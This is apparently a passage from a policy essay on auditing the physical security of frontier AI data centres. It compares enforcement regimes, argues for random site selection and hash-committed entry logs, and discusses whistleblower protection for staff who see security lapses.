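| Standards enforced by government | In-person inspections, audits and government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Audits by third-party assessors | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Third-party audits and a public register | Medium to low | Medium to low |
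| Self-regulation with government help | No compulsory checks | Low | Low |

Penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in, are the most informative item in the table. The objection is cost, and Mitch and colleagues expect the first approach to burden companies most. It would also need a new law from Congress. They think the choice should depend on the danger. Strict rules make sense if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, while an industry scheme might be justified if the risks seem milder.

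A public register of certified companies could start without waiting for Congress, but its value would depend on who chooses what the auditor sees. Suppose a company keeps weights at ten sites and two have serious faults. An auditor who visits three sites at random has a 47 percent chance of missing both bad ones, which falls to 22 percent with five visits. If the company picks the sites, the auditor may never see a bad one. Random selection costs little and reveals no secrets, so a certificate without it deserves less trust. It would also help if someone other than the company appointed the auditor, since an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient.

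Even a good inspection shows only the state of a site on the day of the visit. Guo and Tomlinson make this criticism of traditional audits in general, and recommend building continuous monitoring and compliance checks into AI data centres from the start. They are writing about the computing environment, but the same approach could work for doors.

The operator could calculate a hash of each day's entry log and send it to the auditor. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one log entry would almost certainly change it. The auditor can't tell from the hash who entered or when. During a later inspection, the operator shows the full log, and the auditor recalculates the hash to check whether anyone has altered the log since the operator sent the original hash. Like a backup of the log, this wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start, or an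 employee who let a friend in behind her.

Auditors need people who work at the data centre to tell them about security lapses. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their government-led approach. SB 53 already protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it probably doesn't cover a contractor's guard who sees colleagues prop the same door open every night.
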